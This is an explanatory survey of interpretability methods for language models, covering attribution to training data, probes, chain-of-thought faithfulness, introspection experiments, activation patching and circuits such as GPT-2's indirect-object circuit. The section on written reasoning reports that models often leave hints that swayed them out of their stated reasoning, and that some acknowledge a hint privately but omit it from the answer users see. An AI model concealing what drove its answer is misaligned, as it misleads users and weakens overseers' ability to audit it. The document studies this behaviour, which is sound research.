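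Where the matches fall within a reply may also be informative. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B and found 86% of the copied tokens in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. It concluded that copying is concentrated in the reasoning, but a decision is usually far shorter than the reasoning before it, so it would contain few of the copied tokens even if the model copied at the same rate throughout. The fraction of tokens in each part that match would be a better measure.

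### Searching for similar text

A source that expresses the same idea in other words needs a different kind of search. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built one into Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. A separate, smaller model turned each of about 11 billion chunks of training text into a vector of 1,024 numbers. When Steerling writes a chunk, the program averages its internal vectors over the chunk's tokens, and a small network translates the average into the other model's vector space. The program then retrieves the training chunks with the highest cosine similarity,

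sim(q, d) = q · d / (|q| |d|)

where q is the translated vector and d the vector of a training chunk. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Madsen and colleagues label this "Similarity not causation" and state that they do not estimate the effect of removing a training example. But they want the scores to reflect Steerling's own representations, and argue that this is guaranteed when the encoder used for retrieval also feeds the model's predictions. Their system does not meet that condition, because its index holds another model's vectors and depends on a learned translation. When they searched the index for 1,000 chunks already in it, the right chunk was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the fast, approximate search works, but not that the retrieved text influenced an output. In *Interpretation Meets Safety*,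 Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) likewise consider similarity methods in general effective for finding related data but unable to establish causality.

### Completing passages that were not in the training data

A model's output can match a training text that did not cause it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

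Near-duplicates explain most of this. The team took a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one in the original data. They also tried a much stricter filter, deleting any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage. About 1% of the passages then survived, and a larger share of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that text.

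Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-copy test while training a version of OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens. They removed all exact copies of 1,000 memorised passages, but the new model still completed 74.4% of them. The passages included many software licences and other boilerplate, which probably explains the higher figure. Deleting one exact wording of a licence leaves many copies that differ only in a name or a year.

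For the original models, a search tool would have found an exact source for each of these passages. Yet a large share of the completions did not depend on the exact copies, because the near-copies were enough without them. The exact copies may therefore have contributed to the original models' completions without being necessary.

Someone can also hide a source deliberately. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have seen and created up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, in one test by replacing about half the tokens with random ones. After further training on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the original word for word, though no training example contained a long unbroken stretch of it.

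A text match therefore helps identify documents whose removal might be worth testing. A complete search that finds no match supports the claim that the model did not copy the passage whole from a single document, but the model could still have reconstructed it from documents that nearly match.

### Probes and control tasks

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for concepts in them as well as words in its training data. The standard tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations while leaving the model alone. To build a probe for harmful requests, they run the model on thousands of prompts labelled harmful or harmless and record the activation vector h at some layer. They then use gradient descent to find weights w and a constant b such that

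p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the others. Finally, they measure the probe's accuracy on new prompts. With w = (2, 0) and b = −2, for example, the activation h = (3, 1) gives w·h + b = 4, so the probe puts the probability of harm at about 98%.

Like the neuron that predicts "Austin", an accurate probe may detect information that the model does not use. This probe uses only the first number in h, and the rest of the network might use only the second. Madsen and colleagues cite 2021 work in which probes extracted properties that were present in the token embeddings but that the model did not use.

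High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. A control task tests for this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, such as a 0 or 1 assigned to each word at random. Suppose a probe is 95% accurate on the real labels and 90% accurate on the random ones. The probe can evidently memorise which label goes with each word, so its 95% accuracy is weak evidence about how the model organises information. It would be stronger evidence if accuracy on the random labels were only 55%. Another control is to train a probe on the input embeddings, before any layer has processed them. If that probe does equally well, the words alone were enough to predict the label, and the deeper layer may have added nothing.

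These controls strengthen the evidence that a concept is available at a layer, but they do not test whether anything downstream uses it. They also do not remove the problem that probes can succeed on randomised embeddings. A well-controlled probe sets a lower bound on what an activation contains, but a failed probe does not show that the information is absent, since a different probe might have found it. Lee and colleagues also report that probes for hallucinations, jailbreaks and bias often generalise poorly to new tasks and datasets.

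### Attention weights and gradients

A high attention weight shows that a head can move information from one position to another, which is a reason to test whether that information affects the output. The weight alone doesn't establish that it does. If a head at "is" gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.9, the value vector at "Dallas" gets 90% of the weight in the head's sum. But that vector may be close to zero, or later blocks may not use the information the head moves.

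Gradient saliency, which scores each token by the gradient of the output with respect to it, can miss an important token when the output has levelled off. For example, the function f(x) = min(x, 1) has a gradient of zero at x = 10, although setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the distance. With a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 0.1 and the distance is 10, so the score is 1, which equals the change in f.

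When a prompt has many tokens, their scores add up to the total change between the baseline and the full prompt, but a single token's score need not equal the effect of removing it. The scores also depend on the baseline. Madsen and colleagues use a mask token, which regularly marked missing text in Steerling's training, whereas an embedding of zeros may never have appeared in a model's training. Because integrated gradients runs the model on altered embeddings, it is partly an experiment rather than purely a reading method.

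### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but this chain of thought may not explain how they reached the answer. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish correct reasoning, whose steps are valid, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A model could write a valid derivation of an answer that it had in fact taken from a remark in the prompt.

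Researchers test for this with hint experiments. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. If the model switches to C consistently enough to rule out chance, the hint caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports such experiments on reasoning models from several families. A Claude Sonnet model rated 69.7% of the texts faithful, while a pipeline that combined text patterns with another model rated 82.6% faithful. The gap was much larger for some hints, such as those that appealed to the user's opinion, where Sonnet's figure was 43 percentage points lower. So a faithfulness rate depends partly on what the judge accepts as an acknowledgement. Across all the families, models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often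 than hints that invited them to break rules. Some also acknowledged a hint in their private reasoning but left it out of the answer that users see.

These experiments establish that a hint affected the answer by comparing answers with and without it, so the conclusion would hold even if the model had written no reasoning. In ordinary use there is no such comparison, and the reasoning can only suggest what to test. For example, if it mentions the user's opinion, one can delete the opinion and ask again. But the figures above suggest that the opinion may have affected the answer even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Planted hints are also easy to describe in a sentence, and nobody knows whether models mention harder-to-describe influences at similar rates.

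Shen and colleagues try to judge individual cases by comparing a model's written steps with a trace of its internal computation. Their method outperformed competing methods on four datasets. But the labels in these datasets are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, so the results show that the method agrees with those signs, not directly that it captures what happened inside the model.

### Asking a model about its internal states

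A model can also answer questions about its own processing, but its training data contains many human descriptions of introspection that it could imitate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first appeared in 2025) tested such answers in cases where the correct answer was known. To get a vector for each of 50 concepts, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word for the concept, and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and on some trials added one of the vectors to the residual stream.

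At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly, in about 20% of injection trials. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The vectors did not increase affirmative answers to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward saying yes does not explain the successes. In one failed trial, with the "ocean" vector injected, the model denied detecting anything but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

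Another of Lindsey's experiments tested Claude's account of where an output came from. The experimenters inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's reply as if Claude had written it, then asked whether it had meant to. Claude called the word an accident. When they repeated this with the "bread" vector added to the activations before that point, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. But the second answer was false, because the experimenters had inserted the word both times.

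Lindsey considers a model's report about its own internal state genuinely introspective only if the report is accurate, depends causally on that state, and is not inferred from the model's previous output. The model must also represent the state internally and base its report on that representation. It is not enough for the state to make the model more likely to say a particular word. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for this last condition.

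Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the injection experiments do not separate detecting an injection from noticing that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt tells the model it is obsessed with a concept, but nothing is injected into its activations. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections, but both also reported injected thoughts in the new condition. When the models could choose "altered prompt" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose the option for no intervention.

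Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, so their results do not show that Claude would make the same mistake. Lindsey's yes-or-no detection test cannot rule it out, however. Opus 4.1 seems unlikely to have been responding only to the size of the activations, which is the simplest version of their alternative explanation. Random vectors had to be larger than the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then they produced reports in only 9 of 100 trials.

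Singh and colleagues also looked at experiments in which models learn, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. Probes given only the input embeddings predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, so success at this task doesn't show that a model has access to its activations. In one such study, Gemma-3-27B predicted how strongly it would favour a false statement in the prompt with 42% accuracy, while a probe given only the names of two entities reached 50%. In another, when Singh and colleagues recomputed the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the texts, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

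Whether a model reports an injected concept can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By default, the model reported an injection 0.3% of the time. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it did so 39.9% of the time, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The team also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to logits at an earlier layer, and found signs of detection in the residual stream even without the document. These signs faded in the last layers.

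The answers also carried some information about which of nine concepts the team had injected, 1.05 bits with the document and 0.61 bits without it. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give 3.17 bits. The measured information counts against the strongest form of a criticism by Lederman and Mahowald, cited by Singh and colleagues, that models detect an anomaly but cannot tell what it is.

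Injection experiments support the causal claim that a particular change to the activations altered the model's report. Outside these experiments, a model's statement about its own state is at most a reason to investigate further. A denial is even weaker evidence, because these models often missed concepts that researchers had injected.

### Translating activations into text

Researchers can train another model to read a model's activations instead of asking the model about itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activation vectors, such as what topic they concern. Each oracle is a retrained copy of the model under study that receives the original model's activations at placeholder positions in its prompt. Training on varied questions with known answers allowed the oracles to handle new kinds of question, and they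 matched or beat other interpretability methods on benchmarks for auditing models.

An oracle is a language model, so it can produce a fluent answer that the activation does not support. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those on which enough samples agree. This removes some invented answers, but an oracle can also be consistently wrong. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out the opposite problem, that an activation may contain a concept the oracle cannot put into words. The input-only control would be useful here too. If a model given only the original prompt can answer the same question, a correct answer from the oracle does not show that it read anything beyond the prompt's words.

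Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for questions with known answers. They train two language models together. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a description, and a reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation:

ĥ = R(V(h))

Training rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h. A description that left out most of what h contains would not allow a close reconstruction, so the reconstruction provides a check that an ordinary oracle lacks. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the team also reports a practical test in which automated investigators had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Investigators with access to these descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned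 model's training data.

Neither check validates every claim in a description. Suppose it reads "The user is asking about Texas and seems impatient." The reconstructor might recover h almost entirely from "Texas", so the impatience could be invented with little effect on the reconstruction. If deleting "and seems impatient" made the reconstruction much worse, that would suggest the phrase carries information about h, though the two networks might be using it as a code for something else. As with a probe, h may also contain the user's impatience without the answer depending on it. To test whether the answer does depend on it, one would have to reconstruct an activation from the edited description, put it in place of h, and let the model continue.

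## Experiments that change parts of a running model

A probe can show that an activation carries information about Texas or about an impatient user. To test whether the model's answer depends on that activation, researchers change it and run the rest of the network. The methods differ mainly in what they replace the activation with.

### Removing a component

In an ablation experiment, a researcher removes a component's contribution and compares the model's new output with its normal one. Later layers still take input from the place where the component wrote, so removing the contribution means replacing it with some other value.

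The simplest ablation replaces a component's output with zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) reports that zero ablation gave noisy results and points out that zero is an arbitrary value. Suppose a component outputs 6 on prompts about Texas and 4 on all others. Later layers may rely on a baseline of about 5. Setting the output to 0 removes this baseline along with the information about Texas, so the model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to Texas. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps the baseline and removes only what varies.

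Replacing a component's value with an average removes only the information that varies across the averaged prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name appears twice. Averaging over such sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task, so they averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three different names. Resample ablation instead takes the component's value from one other prompt, which guarantees that the component does sometimes produce that value.

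Mueller and colleagues warn that replacing a component's activity with different values can uncover different kinds of components. Two papers that report ablating the same head may therefore describe different experiments. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for models that score other models' replies, recommends zero ablation only when no contrasting prompt is available.

### Copying activations between runs

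Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of a model. In the first run, the researcher gives the model a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and records its activations. In the second run, the model gets a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, the model gets the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value recorded in the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that affects which city the model names.

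Researchers usually measure the effect with a logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and normalise it:

score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the score is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The patch has restored three quarters of the logit difference lost in the corrupted run. A component that pushes towards the wrong answer gets a negative score.

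The score is unreliable when the clean and corrupted prompts produce nearly the same logit difference. If the clean value is 0.55 and the corrupted value is 0.50, a patch that raises the logit difference by only 0.10 scores 2 (0.10 / 0.05). In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) checked whether this affected their results by discarding pairs of prompts less than 0.10 logits apart.

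Patching can reveal a pattern that accompanies a behaviour without explaining it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word that the prompt forbids. One possible explanation was that naming the word draws the model's attention to it. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern does not distinguish failures from successes.

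Rana then patched in activations from runs without the instruction. This had no effect in early layers, but in layers 20 to 27 it raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 when the model had obeyed and lowered it by up to 0.15 when the model had failed. The late layers therefore carry the instruction's effect. In 27% of failures, the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely.

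### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let x be the corrupted prompt and x′ the clean one. Let z and z′ be a component's activations on those prompts, m the logit difference, and m(x, z′) the logit difference when the model runs on x with the component set to z′. Then

total effect = m(x′) − m(x)

indirect effect = m(x, z′) − m(x)

direct effect = m(x′, z) − m(x)

The total effect is how much changing the prompt changes the model's output. The indirect effect is the part of the total effect reproduced by changing only this component. The patch score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, which is 3/4 in the example.

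To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the clean prompt but holds the component at its corrupted value. If the logit difference is then 1, the direct effect is 2. The direct and indirect effects sum to 5, although the total effect is only 4. They are guaranteed to sum to the total only if the component and the rest of the network contribute independently, and here they partly duplicate each other. Saying that the component is responsible for "75% of the behaviour" would therefore be misleading, because the rest of the network can produce half of it without the component.

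Interpretability researchers also use "direct" for an effect that travels from one attention head to the logits without passing through any other head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures such effects by replacing a head's output only along chosen paths, while everything else downstream receives the normal value. If a head changes the logit difference by 2 in ordinary patching but by only 0.1 along the direct path, it must be working through later heads. The researcher can then find out which heads by patching the path to each one separately.

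### Restoring and destroying a behaviour

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains the difference with a small imaginary circuit that recognises "Nobel Peace". In this circuit, a neuron activates only if it receives "Peace" directly and "Nobel" through an attention head in the previous layer.

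Corrupting the head, the neuron or the embeddings of the two words breaks the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. Only the neuron is sufficient. If both words are corrupted, restoring the head's output alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who only restored activations would therefore find the neuron but miss the head and the embeddings that feed it.

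Corrupting has the opposite weakness. It misses overdetermined causes, whereas restoring any one of them in a corrupted run brings the answer back.

"Sufficient" here means sufficient given everything else in the corrupted run, which still contains the grammar and the words "is in", and "necessary" means necessary given the replacement value and the ability of later layers to respond. Joshi and colleagues object when researchers show that a patch changes the behaviour and then call the patched components "the mechanism", since patching other components might have worked equally well. They regard testing in both directions as one practical step towards supporting such a claim.

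Abdelsalam and colleagues did test in both directions. They gave four models short Python programs in which a name or comment contradicted the code, such as "odd" where the code tests for even numbers. They patched the residual stream one token and one layer at a time. The median best score was 1.01 at the changed word, around layer 2, and 1.00 at the last token, around layers 23 to 26. A few tokens in between reached 0.52, around layers 10 and 11. The results were similar in both directions.

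The two high scores are not very informative, because patching the changed word in an early layer is almost the same as changing the prompt, and patching the last token in a late layer is almost the same as copying the answer. The main finding is the intermediate tokens, because the set-up did not determine which tokens would carry the information or how few would.

### A gradient shortcut

Patching every component separately takes one run per component, which is impractical for a large model with millions of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass. If a is a component's activation and the patch would change it to a + δ, the estimate is

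m(a + δ) − m(a) ≈ ∇m(a) · δ

This estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. For example, if m(a) = a² and a patch changes a from 1 to 3, the gradient at 1 is 2 and δ is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The true change is 9 − 1 = 8.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds the next term of the approximation, ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of m. In the example H = 2, so the term is 4 and the corrected estimate is exactly 8. The paper also uses the ratio of this term to the first estimate as a warning. Here the ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the error may be as large as the first estimate itself.

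They found that most of the error comes from nonlinearities in the layers after the component rather than in the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Correcting with the network's curvature in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The corrected estimate is closer to the result activation patching would give, so any problem with activation patching also affects it.

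### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues combined these methods in 2022 to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

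"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It works backwards from the logits, using path patching to find the heads that affect them. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called Name Mover Heads, attend to a name and copy it to the output. The paper then looks for what makes these heads attend to Mary and not John, and finds four S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 that reduce their attention to the repeated name. The S-Inhibition Heads rely on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and uses 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

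When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the logit difference was about 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's. They call this faithfulness and show that it is weak evidence, because a simpler circuit that left out several classes of heads came at least as close to the full model. They therefore added a completeness test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when random sets of heads were removed, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which the logit differences diverged by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit omits.

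The circuit did lead to a new prediction. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

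A circuit built from one patch at a time also assumes that each patch's effect stays the same when other parts of the model change. For example, if patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5, it should still do so after an earlier head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why single patches often cannot test this assumption. Suppose two heads have outputs a and b, which are normally a₀ and b₀, and the second head does not respond to the first. An interaction such as 5(a − a₀)(b − b₀) is then zero whenever only one head changes, so no single patch can detect it.

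The problem grows with the number of components. With two components, a cubic polynomial has 10 coefficients. In the idealised case where each component responds linearly to the others, single patches determine only 7 combinations of those coefficients, leaving 30% of the possibilities untested. With five components, they determine 16 out of 56, leaving 71% untested.

Kadu and colleagues tested whether a Name Mover Head's effect in the indirect-object circuit depends on an S-Inhibition Head. They measured the effect with the S-Inhibition Head unchanged, then with it changed. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. For these heads, the effect measured by patching the Name Mover Head alone can be reused when the S-Inhibition Head is also changed. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory,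 partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

### Heads that compensate

To check that they had not missed any Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching in the altered model showed that other heads were now writing the name, and the team labelled eight of them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four had closely resembled Name Movers before the ablation, while others had behaved quite differently. Such self-repair makes preemption a practical problem.

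McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in language models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout caused such compensation because it favors models that can work without those parts, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

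The 5% figure correctly predicts the effect of removing the three heads, but it greatly understates how much they contributed in the normal run. Path patching can measure that contribution because it does not let later heads respond to the change. Wang and colleagues used it to find the Name Movers before they knew about the backups. When Zhang and Nanda later patched one head at a time without restricting the paths, they detected at most one of the three, whether they measured probability or logit difference.

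### Tracing facts, and what the corrupted prompt decides

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for where a model retrieves a fact. They added random noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restored clean activations at different places in the model. They called this causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject, had the largest effect. They concluded that the model recalls the fact in these MLP blocks, and they developed a method for changing facts by editing the weights there.

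Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. Adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. The peak nearly vanished when they replaced the subject, and across various settings it was two to five times lower than with noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's internal mechanisms by creating embeddings unlike any it normally processes. In the indirect-object task, for instance, one head in the first layer normally helps by detecting the repeated name. Under noise, its usual attention pattern largely disappeared, and it appeared to harm performance. Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss the results from noise, however. On some arithmetic tasks, the replaced prompts gave the sharper peak.

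Patching can give different results for two corrupted prompts even when both are natural. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied multiple-choice questions with two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swaps the letter of the correct option and one that swaps its content. A component that only determines which letter to print would matter for the first kind but not the second. They write that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". A patching result explains why the model gave one answer rather than a particular alternative, so a report that omits the alternative is incomplete.

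A patch's score also depends on the metric. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, logit differences of 3, −1 and 2 would correspond to probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88% for "Paris", and the patch that scored 0.75 would score about 0.90 using probability. Using probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because a probability already close to zero can't fall much further. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences and natural replacements. Following their advice removes some of the disagreement between studies, but researchers still have to choose the alternative.

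In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) edited facts at different layers and found that causal tracing gave essentially no guidance about which layer was best for replacing an old fact with a new one. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

One defense of tracing is that it has a different purpose from editing. Tracing is used to find activations that are sufficient to restore an existing answer, whereas editing requires a place where new weights can override that answer, and there may be many such places. This defense seems right, but it implies that a successful edit at a traced layer confirms the tracing only if edits at other layers work less well.

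### Patches outside the normal range

An intervention can also produce activations that the model would never compute by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such shifts with three common methods, and they constructed a small network to show why this matters. It has four inputs and three hidden units:

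u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. The natural inputs that produce "A" are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. The natural inputs that produce "B" are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. No natural input activates u₃.

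A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the two classes' averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This turns the first B input into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A". But u₁ and u₂ are still inactive, and the answer comes entirely from u₃. The patch therefore worked through a unit that the network never uses to recognise A, even though the result seems to confirm a hypothesis about how it does so. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched activation back into the range of natural A inputs, the answer was no longer "A".

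Some unnatural activations are harmless. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. Whether an unnatural activation is harmless also depends on the claim. A researcher who only wants to change the model's answer may not need to know which unit causes the change, but explaining the normal answer requires knowing which unit produces it. Researchers can't test every prompt, so a patch that has no side effects on the tested prompts can still have them on others.

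Grant and colleagues propose training the intervention to keep patched activations close to natural ones that represent the same values. On an artificial task, this reduced the average distance from the natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of patches still had the intended effect. It also reduced the distance in a 7-billion-parameter language model without making the patches less accurate. But they stress that a patch may still activate a hidden unit even when the distance is smaller, and they have no general way to identify the harmful cases. Copying a component's whole output from a real prompt avoids the most extreme values, but that output and the rest of the run may still form a combination that never occurs naturally.

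### Predictions fixed in advance

Even a patch with natural values may fail to distinguish two explanations if both predict the same output. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, November 2026) presents a protocol that addresses this problem. The paper concerns global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it. Engineers can build such a broadcast into a network, but the trained network may not use it as the theory describes.

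Suppose one module of a network stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. The network correctly answers where the football is, but fails when a researcher cuts the channel between the modules. The first module may have sent the holder's name, and the second looked up that person's location in its own memory, which He and Wu call recombination. Or the message may already have contained the location, and the second module just passed it on, which they call relay. Cutting the channel causes the same failure in both cases, so ablation can't distinguish them.

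Their test replaces a message in the network with one from a donor input, chosen so that each explanation predicts a different answer. In the original story, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor story, Bill is in the kitchen and has the football. After the replacement, a network that ignores messages should answer "room", one that relays them should answer "kitchen", and one that recombines them should answer "hospital". He and Wu selected the test cases by this rule before seeing any outputs.

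In calibration on small networks whose design forced them either to relay or to recombine, the test gave the right verdict in all 4,096 cases. The test was then applied to four versions of AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters whose modules communicate only through a broadcast. Replacing the message led to the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the replacement. Relay accounted for 1.0%.

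He and Wu also tested how the message acted. When they kept the donor's message but restored the memory queries the receiving module had made in the original run, the original answer returned in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases. Keeping the original message and installing only the altered queries reproduced the effect of the donor's message equally often. The message therefore worked by changing what the receiving module looked up.

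Other models gave different results. Two models that differed only in their training data both answered nearly every question correctly with the broadcast and failed without it. An ordinary patch also gave identical results for both, because relay and recombination predict the same answer under that patch. The three-answer test showed that one model relayed in 511 of 512 cases and the other recombined in all 512. In another design, replacing the broadcast changed none of 2,048 answers, because a single module had learned to do the whole task.

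The test can also detect a contribution that self-repair hides. He and Wu trained two models with a second route between the modules. Setting the broadcast to zero reduced their correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, so an ablation study would have suggested that the broadcast was almost unnecessary. Yet the donor's message changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined one, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

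He and Wu applied the test to an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using a name that the model had generated and later had to look up in a table. Replacing the name's representation raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. They knew in advance where the name was and which step would read it. Someone investigating an arbitrary reply would first have to find both, then find a donor prompt for which the rival explanations predict different words.

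## Representations spread across many neurons

Most of the experiments described so far change a large part of a network, such as an attention head or the whole residual stream at one token. Making a more exact causal claim requires changing a smaller part, such as a single neuron. But many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, so it is hard to say what an experiment on one of them has changed.

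### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The best-known example, which Anthropic (2023) repeats, is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If ablating a polysemantic neuron changes the output, the neuron evidently mattered on that prompt, but the experiment doesn't show which of its roles mattered.

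The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the concept is present to the extent that the activation points in that direction. Under this hypothesis, a direction may line up with a single neuron, but it usually combines many, and each neuron contributes to many directions.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, which works if only a few features are active at a time. Anthropic (2022) asked why only some neurons match clean features, and noted that such neurons seemed rare in large language models.

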